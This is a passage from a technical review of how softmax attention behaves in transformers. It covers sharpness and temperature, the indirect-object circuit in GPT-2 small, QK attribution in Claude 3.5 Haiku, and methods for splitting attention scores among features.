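| Entmax | 99.8% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Exact zeros alone helped the model little on this task, and scaling accounted for most of the improvement. In sorting, exact zeros made the larger difference. On lists twice as long as those in training, models using softmax or Scalable-Softmax sorted no list entirely correctly, while the model using entmax sorted 99.3 percent correctly and the one using ASEntmax sorted all of them. Even the ASEntmax model scored zero at eight times the training length. It also found only 25.4 percent of the targets in a harder version of the passkey search at 8,000 tokens.

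Sharper attention doesn't help every task. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When a test sequence contained a 70, its score exceeded the others by so much that the head gave it virtually all the weight, and the model answered as if the other numbers weren't there. Entmax, sparsemax and higher temperatures didn't consistently improve results on their tasks.

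### Scores that are too coarse

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes dispersion from another failure that looks the same in the model's output. As the input grows, the gaps between the best candidates may become too small for the learned scores to resolve. The wrong item then gets the highest score, and changing the temperature cannot correct the error.

The card game SET shows dispersion in isolation. Three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card, a layer has to find two cards on the table that complete a set with it. In a layer that Mohsenvand set by hand, the right pair always scores at least 1.5 higher than any other pair, regardless of the number of cards, because attributes take only a few values. A temperature tuned for 8 cards began to fail at 48, and one tuned for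 32 began to fail at 256. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of pairs rose gave the right answer on every deal, up to 364 cards, the largest size tried.

Layers that had learned the game on 8 cards behaved the same way. Their accuracy at 364 cards was 72.0 percent, and it rose to 99.8 percent when Mohsenvand ran the same layers at zero temperature, which keeps only the best-scoring candidates. The learned scores were almost always right, so the softmax had caused nearly all of the errors.

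Setting the softmax temperature to zero does not make a head reliably find the largest item in a long list, because the learned scores can rank the items wrongly. Mohsenvand retrained the softmax network of Veličković and colleagues and found that within each class, the score rose with priority. But each class also had a small fixed offset, and across twenty networks these offsets ranged from 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. With 16 items, the two highest priorities are typically 59 thousandths apart, so the offsets seldom matter and training does little to remove them. With 4,096 items, the typical gap is about a quarter of a thousandth, which is smaller than the offsets, so the head ranks the leading items largely by class.

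Switching one group of ten of these networks to zero temperature raised their accuracy on lists of 4,096 items from 17.6 to 36.3 percent. The offsets alone predict each network's score to within about half a point, so any other cause can have only a small effect. Veličković and colleagues warned that zero temperature would lower accuracy, which this result partly contradicts. The result may not apply to their original networks, because Mohsenvand's copies scored up to 18.5 points below the published figures.

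Mohsenvand's layer receives a bit for every pair of items indicating which has the higher priority, so it doesn't use learned priority scores. For each item, it counts the higher-priority items that pass a learned test, then picks the item with the lowest count. The counts are whole numbers, so the lowest is at least one below the next, however long the list is, unless two items tie. A control network received the same comparisons but used a soft count and a softmax in training.

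| Network | Accuracy with 4,096 items |
|---|---|
| Softmax head, as published | 22.6% |
| The same with adaptive temperature | 24.9% |
| Best earlier method | 62.7% |
| Softmax head, retrained by Mohsenvand | 17.6% |
| The same head read at zero temperature | 36.3% |
| Given comparisons, soft count | 42% |
| The same network read at zero temperature | at least 99.96% |
| Given comparisons, trained and read at zero temperature | at least 99.95% |

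The 62.7 percent figure is probably ASEntmax's, for which Vasylenko and colleagues report more than 60 percent at this size. The last network stayed at least 99.95 percent accurate up to 16,384 items in all ten training runs, and it erred only on sets where the two highest priorities were equal in the computer's arithmetic.

The control separates the two failures well. Accuracy is 42 percent with exact comparisons and a soft reading, and 36.3 percent with learned scores and a hard reading. Only the networks with both exact comparisons and a hard reading get nearly everything right. They also have an easier problem than the softmax head, because the layer compares the priorities for them, so they don't have to learn a score that preserves the order.

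An ordinary attention head could not do this, because its items first interact in the softmax denominator. Mohsenvand's layer compares every pair of items before that stage, which means nearly 17 million ordered pairs for 4,096 items. The general version of the layer, built for questions about relations between items, stores a vector for every pair and updates it using every possible third item, so its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

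## Suppressing the wrong name in GPT-2 small

In the max-finding models, a number's score came almost entirely from its own key, and smaller numbers lost weight only because the largest one dominated the softmax denominator. In a model with several layers, earlier heads can also change a later head's query so that one token scores lower. The other tokens then gain weight even though their scores stay the same.

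The best-known example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes it. The task is called indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

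### Heads that copy and heads that inhibit

The full circuit has 26 heads, but only a short chain of them matters for the softmax. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it, and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before and where. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here the repeated name) attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy this information into the residual stream at "to". Three name mover heads in later layers then form their queries from that residual stream.

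The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position early in the model, passed it through a name mover's OV circuit and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The OV circuit would therefore copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the attention weights must determine which name is copied.

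It also has to come through the query. Because of the causal mask, the model computes the keys for "Mary" and the first "John" without access to the second "John", so these keys can't contain information about which name will be repeated, but the query at the end of the sentence can.

### Removing the inhibition

To test this route, Wang and colleagues developed a method called path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another without changing its other connections. They paired each sentence with a comparison sentence that had a different name in each of the three name slots. They then computed the queries that the name movers would receive if one earlier head's output came from the comparison sentence and all other heads' outputs stayed the same. They ran the original sentence again with these queries, so the name movers computed new attention weights.

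Four heads clearly lowered the logit difference when patched: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers therefore called these four heads "S-inhibition heads".

The experiment works only because the name movers' attention patterns are allowed to change. If those patterns were frozen, replacing the queries would have no effect, and the four heads would seem to do nothing along this route.

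### What lowering one score can do

Suppose a name mover gives a third of its weight to Mary, a third to John, and a third to all the other tokens together. Lowering John's score by 2 multiplies its exponential by exp(−2), or about 0.135. If each third originally contributes 1 to the softmax denominator, the denominator falls from 3 to 2.135, and Mary's weight rises to 1/2.135, or about 0.47.

| Change in scores | Mary | John | All other tokens |
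|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| John lowered by 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| John lowered without limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mary raised by 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both names lowered by 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The other tokens gain by the same factor as Mary, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Inhibition can make John's weight negligible, but it can't increase Mary's weight relative to that of "store" or a comma. In this example, it can never give Mary more than half the total weight.

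The preference for names must therefore come from somewhere else, and the measured weight of 0.59 on Mary suggests how strong it has to be. Suppose Mary and John would get equal weight without inhibition, and inhibition lowers only John's score. Even if inhibition removed John completely, each name would need a weight of about 0.37 beforehand for Mary to end up with 0.59, so the name movers would already have to put about three quarters of their attention on the two names.

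"John" also appears twice, which gives it an advantage. If the three name mentions had equal scores, "John" would get twice as much total weight as "Mary". Inhibition would have to lower the score of each "John" by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, for "Mary" to get more weight.

Suppose the name mover adds 10 logits per unit of attention weight to whichever name it attends to. When John's score is lowered by 2, the head adds about 4 more logits to "Mary" than to "John". Without the inhibition, it adds the same amount to both. If an analyst removes the S-inhibition heads but keeps the attention pattern frozen from the original sentence, the 4-logit difference remains. The analysis then attributes that difference to the "Mary" token and none of it to the S-inhibition heads, even though they lowered John's score.

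Lowering John's score by 2 changes the ratio of Mary's weight to John's by the same factor as raising Mary's score by 2, so the weights on the two names can't fully separate inhibition of John from promotion of Mary. The ratio of Mary's weight to an unrelated token's weight would separate them, because pure inhibition of John leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues infer inhibition from the weight on the names, so the effect they attribute to inhibition could include some direct promotion of "Mary".

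### Position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information. The token signal identifies the repeated name and makes the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal identifies where the repeated name first occurred and makes them attend less to that position, whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues separated the two by running altered sentences and inserting the S-inhibition heads' outputs into the original run. If the altered sentence begins "When John and Mary" and still repeats "John", the token signal stays the same but the position signal is inverted. If it has the original arrangement but random names, the position signal stays the same and the token signal says nothing about Mary or John. The logit differences were:

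| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it, and the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where position is 1 or −1 and token is 1, 0 or −1, fits all six results with an average error of 7 percent of the original difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

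The softmax doesn't guarantee that the two effects add. If each signal shifts the attention scores by a fixed amount, the shifts add in the logarithm of the ratio between the two attention weights. But a name mover's effect on the logits depends on the difference between the weights, which levels off as one of them approaches 1. The formula summarises the output of the whole model, not the attention scores.

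Wang and colleagues don't fully know what the position signal consists of. Putting more text before the sentence changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57, so they expect the signal to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions of "John".

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on new sentences, without the random-name condition. Their fit was 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × token, which is close to the original. They also looked for the heads that carry each signal. Among whole heads, they chose 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and 8.10 for token, though 7.9 alone matched the token signal just as well as 8.10.

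Learned directions within the heads separated the signals better, reducing the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for token. The typical error is still about 1.4 logits or more, nearly as much as the 1.5 logits by which inverting the token signal changes the prediction. Some of that error is ordinary variation between sentences, which a formula with two signals can't capture. The evidence for two signals is good, but the evidence that particular heads specialise in one of them is weaker. (Kamath and colleagues have since found inhibition between individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.)

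### When both names are repeated

The circuit detects repetition, so it should make more errors when the correct name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

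If the query lowers both names' scores equally, as in the last row of the weights table, the ratio between their weights doesn't change, and weight moves to the other tokens. The inhibition helps only to the extent that it lowers the score for "John" more than the score for the other name.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied how the model gets most of these sentences right. In their sentences, a second "Mary" lowered the average logit difference from 3.48 to 2.12, and a third lowered it to 1.23. The model used the same heads as before. S-inhibition head 8.6 split its attention about equally between the later mentions of the two names, but heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to "John", so the inhibition still favoured "Mary" overall, by a smaller margin. The model also did better when "Mary"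 was the first name in the sentence, which Nainani and colleagues trace to an early head that tends to favour whichever name came first.

They also found that the isolated circuit did better than the whole model. With a third "Mary", it reached a logit difference of 3.17, compared with the model's 1.23. Researchers isolate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. Here, this removed the paths by which the later mentions of "Mary" reach the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit detected only the repeated "John" and always correctly inhibited that name. The high score was therefore an artefact of the method, and adding the missing paths lowered it to 0.97, much closer to the model's.

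### Writing against a name

Wang and colleagues noticed that two other heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower its logit, even though "Mary" is the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that for head 10.7 this is one instance of a more general behaviour. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

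McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. In the OV circuit, attending to a token lowers that token's own logit, and for 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the token is among the ten most suppressed. In the QK circuit, a query that represents a prediction of some token scores that same token highest 95.7 percent of the time. When they removed everything else the head does, this mechanism accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. They don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

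Copy suppression is still visible when the attention pattern is frozen, because the head suppresses a name through the value it copies. If the head puts half its weight on "Mary", and its OV circuit lowers the "Mary" logit by 4 per unit of weight, the "Mary" token contributes −2 to that logit under the frozen pattern. The S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers does not appear as a term like this, because they lower the name movers' weight on "John", and a frozen pattern contains only the resulting weights.

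Even for copy suppression, freezing a head's attention pattern hides what the head responds to. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because later heads compensated. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of this compensation to the two heads that suppress "Mary". These heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to it less and suppress it less. If their attention patterns were frozen, they would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength, and the name movers would look more important than they are.

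Much of the rest comes from backup heads. These also copy names, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to that name more. This is also a change in attention, so freezing removes it.

### Suppression during training

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced the same task through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. They found that the models learned to copy names before they learned to suppress the wrong one. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 31.7 percent of the time at step 2,000 of 143,000, although its general language modelling was improving steadily.

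At that point a group of heads was already copying the repeated name into the output. Dahiya and Blondin confirmed this by changing only the value vectors these heads read at the name's first mention. This lowered the original name's logit and raised the substituted name's. The attention weights played no part in the change, so a calculation with the attention pattern frozen would have predicted it correctly.

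The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at step 2,000, with less than 1 percent of its attention on the second mention of that name. That share rose to 85 percent a thousand steps later and 93 percent by the end of training. Copying the head's final parameters into the early model made that model prefer the correct name on average and closed 35 percent of the gap to the finished model. The same operation closed 68 percent of the gap in the version with 410 million parameters and 41 percent in the version with 1 billion. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the model below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of the early one.

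This Pythia head shares features with both kinds of suppression in GPT-2 small. It attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John", as the S-inhibition heads do, but its output also directly lowers the logit of "John", as in copy suppression. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the logit difference fell from 3.79 to 1.13. That drop includes both the head's direct effect on the logit and any effect on later heads' queries, so it doesn't show how much of the suppression would remain if the attention pattern were frozen.

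## Choosing an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by replacing one head's output at a time in a model with 144 heads. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger, and the company's researchers usually trace its computation through features rather than whole heads. Their main tool is the attribution graph, which maps how features affect one another on a single prompt while every attention pattern stays frozen. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph for a multiple-choice question doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

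### What an attribution graph contains

To build these graphs, Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the model's feedforward layers. It has up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token. The graph for a prompt has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the output tokens and the errors that the substitute makes. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

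(activation of s) × (total strength of the linear paths from s to t)

These paths run through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits, using the recorded attention weights. For every feature, the incoming edges add up exactly to the input that determines whether the feature becomes active, because freezing makes every path linear.

In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but it shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph's edges cannot show.

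The loss is much greater when a user asks in what year World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model's reply begins "Answer: (" and continues with "B". The graph correctly traces this "B" to the token "B" in the question, partly through a feature for text that follows "(B)". But if the model had wrongly chosen 1776, the graph would presumably look much the same, with "A" in place of "B". The heads copy the label of whichever option they attend to, so the choice between the options happens in the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on the correct answer, and interventions showed that these mattered a great deal, but the graph couldn't show how they led to "B".

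### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added a method called QK attribution to fill this gap. It starts from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features plus a constant bias and an error. Suppose feature i has activation uᵢ and direction fᵢ at the query position, and feature j has activation vⱼ and direction fⱼ at the key position. Multiplying out the dot product of query and key gives

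s = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms involving biases and errors

where W is W_QᵀW_K/√d. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a 2026 paper, spells out the bias terms: query features paired with the key's bias, the query's bias paired with key features, and the two biases paired with each other. The number in brackets depends only on the two features and the head, so it is the same on every prompt. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 feature pairs, which analysts sort by size.

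Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads to examine, so they compute how much each head contributes to each edge. This is hard when an edge spans many layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They avoid the problem by placing an autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one layer of attention.

For the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carries the answer's label to the end of the prompt. In these heads' attention scores, the "correct answer" features on the key side interact strongly with two parts of the query: a feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and the constant bias. The heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more when the model is about to give one. In the mechanism the researchers had proposed,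 earlier heads have already copied "B" onto the tokens of "1945", so a head that attends there can copy the label to the end of the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation by hand. They lowered the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B, and in further runs they also added these features to the keys of option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which supports the mechanism. Lowering B's scores alone can't change the ratio of a head's weight on A to its weight on C, since their scores stay the same, but adding the features to one of them changes that ratio.

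It is less clear how the model marks 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 as the year the war ended and features for "end of World War 2" in the question seem to contribute, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

A similar test used the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted generic aunts' names instead. This required steering in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, perhaps because later heads start attending when earlier ones stop. When the attention patterns of all unsteered heads were frozen, steering in fewer than half as many heads was enough. Freezing prevents this compensation, just as it prevents the backup heads in GPT-2 small from compensating.

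In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches raise the score of "Sue". One pairs "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", and the other pairs two features for the names of aunts and uncles. The matches add in the score, so their effects on the ratio of two attention weights multiply. If each match adds 2 to the score, a token with one match gets about 7 times the weight of a token with none, and a token with both gets about 55 times. The QK circuit only adds the matches, but the exponential makes the head come close to requiring both.

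Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing what a head does across ordinary text, to study an answer-selecting head beyond multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also worked in sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers, each time matching a query about what the model was about to produce with keys that marked some content as relevant. The features for these marks are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced and have examined only a handful of cases.

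### Yellow bananas and red bananas

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the stated color.

In the attribution graphs, the answer to the yellow question depends on a feature for plausible properties of things, and the answer to the red question depends on a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, and the differences in that input don't explain why one becomes active rather than the other.

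A group of heads called concordance heads carries the information in the yellow case, and a different group, called discordance heads, carries it in the red case. The query comes from the color and the key from "banana". A match between yellow and banana raises the concordance heads' scores for "banana" and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while a mismatch between red and banana has the opposite effect. Each group's OV circuit then converts what it reads at "banana" into that group's answer.

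To test this, Kamath and colleagues started from the yellow question and steered the queries of both groups of heads, raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

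The same heads respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a query feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the feature for the second number. This interaction raises the concordance heads' scores when the second number is 5 and lowers them when it is 6. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum and compares it with 23.

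If the attention pattern were frozen from the yellow question, the concordance heads would keep attending to "banana" after the color changed to red, which would preserve the evidence for "Yes". QK attribution shows why the score for "banana" would fall. But how much attention weight "banana" loses also depends on the other tokens' scores, and steering the query can change those too.

### Ratios and shares

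Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attribution explains attention scores but not the competition among them. It produces the terms for every position, including negative terms, but the researchers still had to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

For any two tokens, however, the terms are enough for an exact account, because the log ratio of the weights is a difference of scores:

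log(aᵢ/aⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ = (sum of the terms for i) − (sum of the terms for j)

Terms that are the same for both tokens cancel. The remaining terms measure how much each pair of features contributed to one token scoring higher than the other, excluding contributions from the autoencoder's error terms.

Suppose a head gives the text of every option 3 points for being an option, and gives "1945" another 3 points through its "correct answer" features. Treat each option as one token, and suppose 40 other tokens score 0. (These numbers are invented.)

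| Change | Weight on 1945 | Weight on 1776 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.04 | 20 |
| No points for being an option | 0.32 | 0.02 | 20 |
| No points for being correct | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4,000 other tokens instead of 40 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 20 |

The points for being an option make up half the score of "1945", but they add nothing to its lead over "1776". They do raise the options' weight relative to the rest of the text. Without them, the weight on "1945" falls from 0.83 to 0.32.

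A token's total share is harder to divide among features. It follows from the score differences with every token the query can attend to:

1/aᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)

Each difference on the right is a sum of feature terms. But the share depends on the sum of the exponentials of these differences, and the exponential of a sum doesn't split into separate contributions. The effect of removing one term depends on which others remain, so the weight can't be divided uniquely among the pairs of features. A longer text also lowers the share without changing any term in the token's own score, as the last row shows.

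Ratios of attention weights are enough to explain the multiple-choice answer if the head copies all labels equally strongly, because the option with more weight then gets the larger boost. Explaining the banana example requires the whole softmax denominator, not just ratios, because the result depends on how much of a head's total attention goes to "banana".

### The foreign city

A head can also choose a token because the other candidates' scores are low. Luger and colleagues found such a head in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tokens it attends between are mostly places, with some people and teams. In test sentences, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

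The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

The pattern also appears in the geometry of queries and keys. Subtracting the average from the head's country queries, and likewise from its city keys, leaves only what is specific to each place. After this subtraction, the cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, so they point in partly opposite directions. The average for cities elsewhere was +0.01. Countries and their own cities are positively aligned in the residual stream, at +0.17, before the head's matrices reverse the sign.

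So being foreign adds almost nothing to a city's score. Suppose every city gets 4 points for being a place, and a country's own cities lose 2. Among five cities, one of them foreign, the foreign city gets 65 percent of the weight. Without same-set suppression it would get 20 percent, though its own score would still be 4. An analyst who examined only the attended pair would find the general attraction between places but miss the negative terms for the other four cities, which are why the foreign city gets the most weight.

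Same-set suppression explains the head's behavior less fully on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, as suppression predicts. But replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27, and the largest term for "Ivory Coast" was a positive interaction with a Zambian feature, so something beyond suppression must have raised the weight to 0.87. Luger and colleagues regard suppression as only part of what the head does with places.

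They also note that because they study one query and one key at a time, "any logic that depends on competition among keys would be invisible to us". Their example is a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, which it could do just by giving the preferred kind higher scores. The foreign-city result shows that carefully built sentences can expose some of this logic, but someone has to guess the rule before writing them.

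### Other ways to take scores apart

Anthropic's researchers had already tried to build the softmax into a decomposition. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update that came before QK attribution, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues said their biggest remaining question was why models attend where they do. Their method, QK diagonalization, learns matched query and key features, adds up the scores these produce, applies a softmax and compares the result with the real attention pattern. Competition between positions therefore affects which features the method learns. But when each feature could use only one query direction and one key direction, the researchers struggled to reproduce the patterns with few active features. The method relied almost entirely on about a thousand features for repeating earlier text, however many features it had in total.

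*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no training. It averages the products of queries and keys over pairs that match in some property, such as naming the same category, and subtracts the average over pairs that don't. The difference isolates the directions in which the head represents that property. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, one direction was enough to represent each of five categories, including fruits and animals. Swapping the components along these directions between the keys of two tokens moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other. An analyst has to choose the property in advance, and the method attributes attention scores rather than the weights that softmax computes from them.

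Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model by fine-tuning GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo with a gate on every query-key pair and a penalty on open gates. Only 0.22 percent of the connections stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent in OLMo, and loss rose slightly. In GPT-2's attribution graphs, explaining 90 percent of an edge took 16 times fewer query-key pairs on average. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

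This makes the pattern much easier to read, but the tokens still compete, because the gates act after the softmax and the remaining weights aren't rescaled to sum to one. A token behind a closed gate sends no information, yet its score still adds to the softmax denominator and lowers the weights of the tokens behind open gates. An analyst who looks only at the open connections would miss that effect. A gated head can also close all its gates and pass on nothing, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow.

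### Bringing in the competing tokens

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe the output features of heads in GPT-2 small with rules. In one rule, "://" followed later by "com" activates a feature for the end of a web address. For each rule, they searched for a distractor, a competing key feature that attracts more attention from the same query and works against the output. "Twitter" is a distractor for the web-address rule. Between 5 and 25 percent of the examples that fit a rule also contained its distractor, and those examples had weaker activations on average.

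Adding distractor words to the start of a text weakened the output feature further with each copy. A growing softmax denominator would have this effect, but these distractors also suppress the feature through the OV circuit, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Distractors whose values don't affect the output feature would isolate the denominator's effect.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, compared a token with all its competitors at once by replacing the softmax with a simpler measure. Their "relative attention" is a token's score minus the average score of all the others. This equals the average of the log ratios between that token's weight and each of the others, so it splits exactly into feature terms. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, split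 relative attention along the axes given by a singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix. For heads involved in choosing the right name in Pythia-160M, one to four of these axes typically accounted for all of the relative attention. When the researchers rotated the axes at random, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few of them.

The softmax gives the strongest competitors far more importance than an average does, since an average counts all competitors equally. If a token has a score of 3 and its competitors are one token with a score of 6 and eight with scores of 0, its relative attention is positive, at 2.3, but it gets less than 5 percent of the weight. A token needs positive relative attention to get more than an equal share, but having it doesn't guarantee that share.

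*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that uses the softmax itself to find the causes of a token's attention weight. Each candidate cause is the output of one earlier component along one axis of the QK matrix. ACC++ computes what each candidate adds to the scores of all tokens and ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the weight of the attended token. It then removes candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the softmax each time, until that weight falls below a threshold. A candidate that raises every score equally doesn't affect the weight, so it need not be counted as a cause.

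The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from the earlier method. For the task of choosing the right name, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Not all of this reduction comes from the softmax, because ACC++ also defines its candidates more narrowly. In GPT-2 small, the traces suggest that when the right name comes second, S-inhibition head 8.6 helps to exclude the wrong name by adding to the query a feature that matches the right one. The head would then be promoting the right name rather than inhibiting the wrong one, but a language model wrote the feature's description, which is only suggestive.

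ACC++ is the only one of these methods that traces causes by their effect on the attention weight, with all competing tokens included. However, it depends on a threshold set by a rule of thumb, and removing the top candidates one by one doesn't guarantee the smallest set of causes. Its graph connects causes only to the attending token and the attended one. Competing tokens enter the calculation but have no connections in the graph, so in the foreign-city sentences an analyst would have to examine the four competing cities separately.

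## Counting matching tokens with a reference token

The heads described so far are useful because they favour particular tokens. To count how often "apple" occurs in a list, a model needs a number that depends on how many tokens match. A softmax head is poorly suited to this because its output is an average.

If a head attends equally to every token of the sequence a, a, b, where each a has the value 1 and b has the value 0, it outputs 2/3. On a, a, b, a, a, b it outputs 4/6, the same number. Yu and Ha (2026) give the general argument in *What Softmax Throws Away*. Repeating the input r times multiplies both the weighted sum of the values and the softmax denominator by r, so the factor cancels. This holds for any scores, as long as each copy gets the same score and value as the original. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that without position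 information, a transformer layer can compute the proportion of tokens that match but not their number.

Attending more selectively makes this worse. If a head puts all its weight on c identical matching tokens, each gets a weight of 1/c, so the weighted sum of their values equals the value of a single token, and the output is the same for one match as for a hundred. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) reports this effect in networks trained to label each cell of a coloured grid with the number of cells of that colour. The standard transformer failed to learn the task. A variant without the softmax scored 100 percent. It learned to give same-coloured cells a fixed weight and other cells almost none, so the weighted sum grew with the count.

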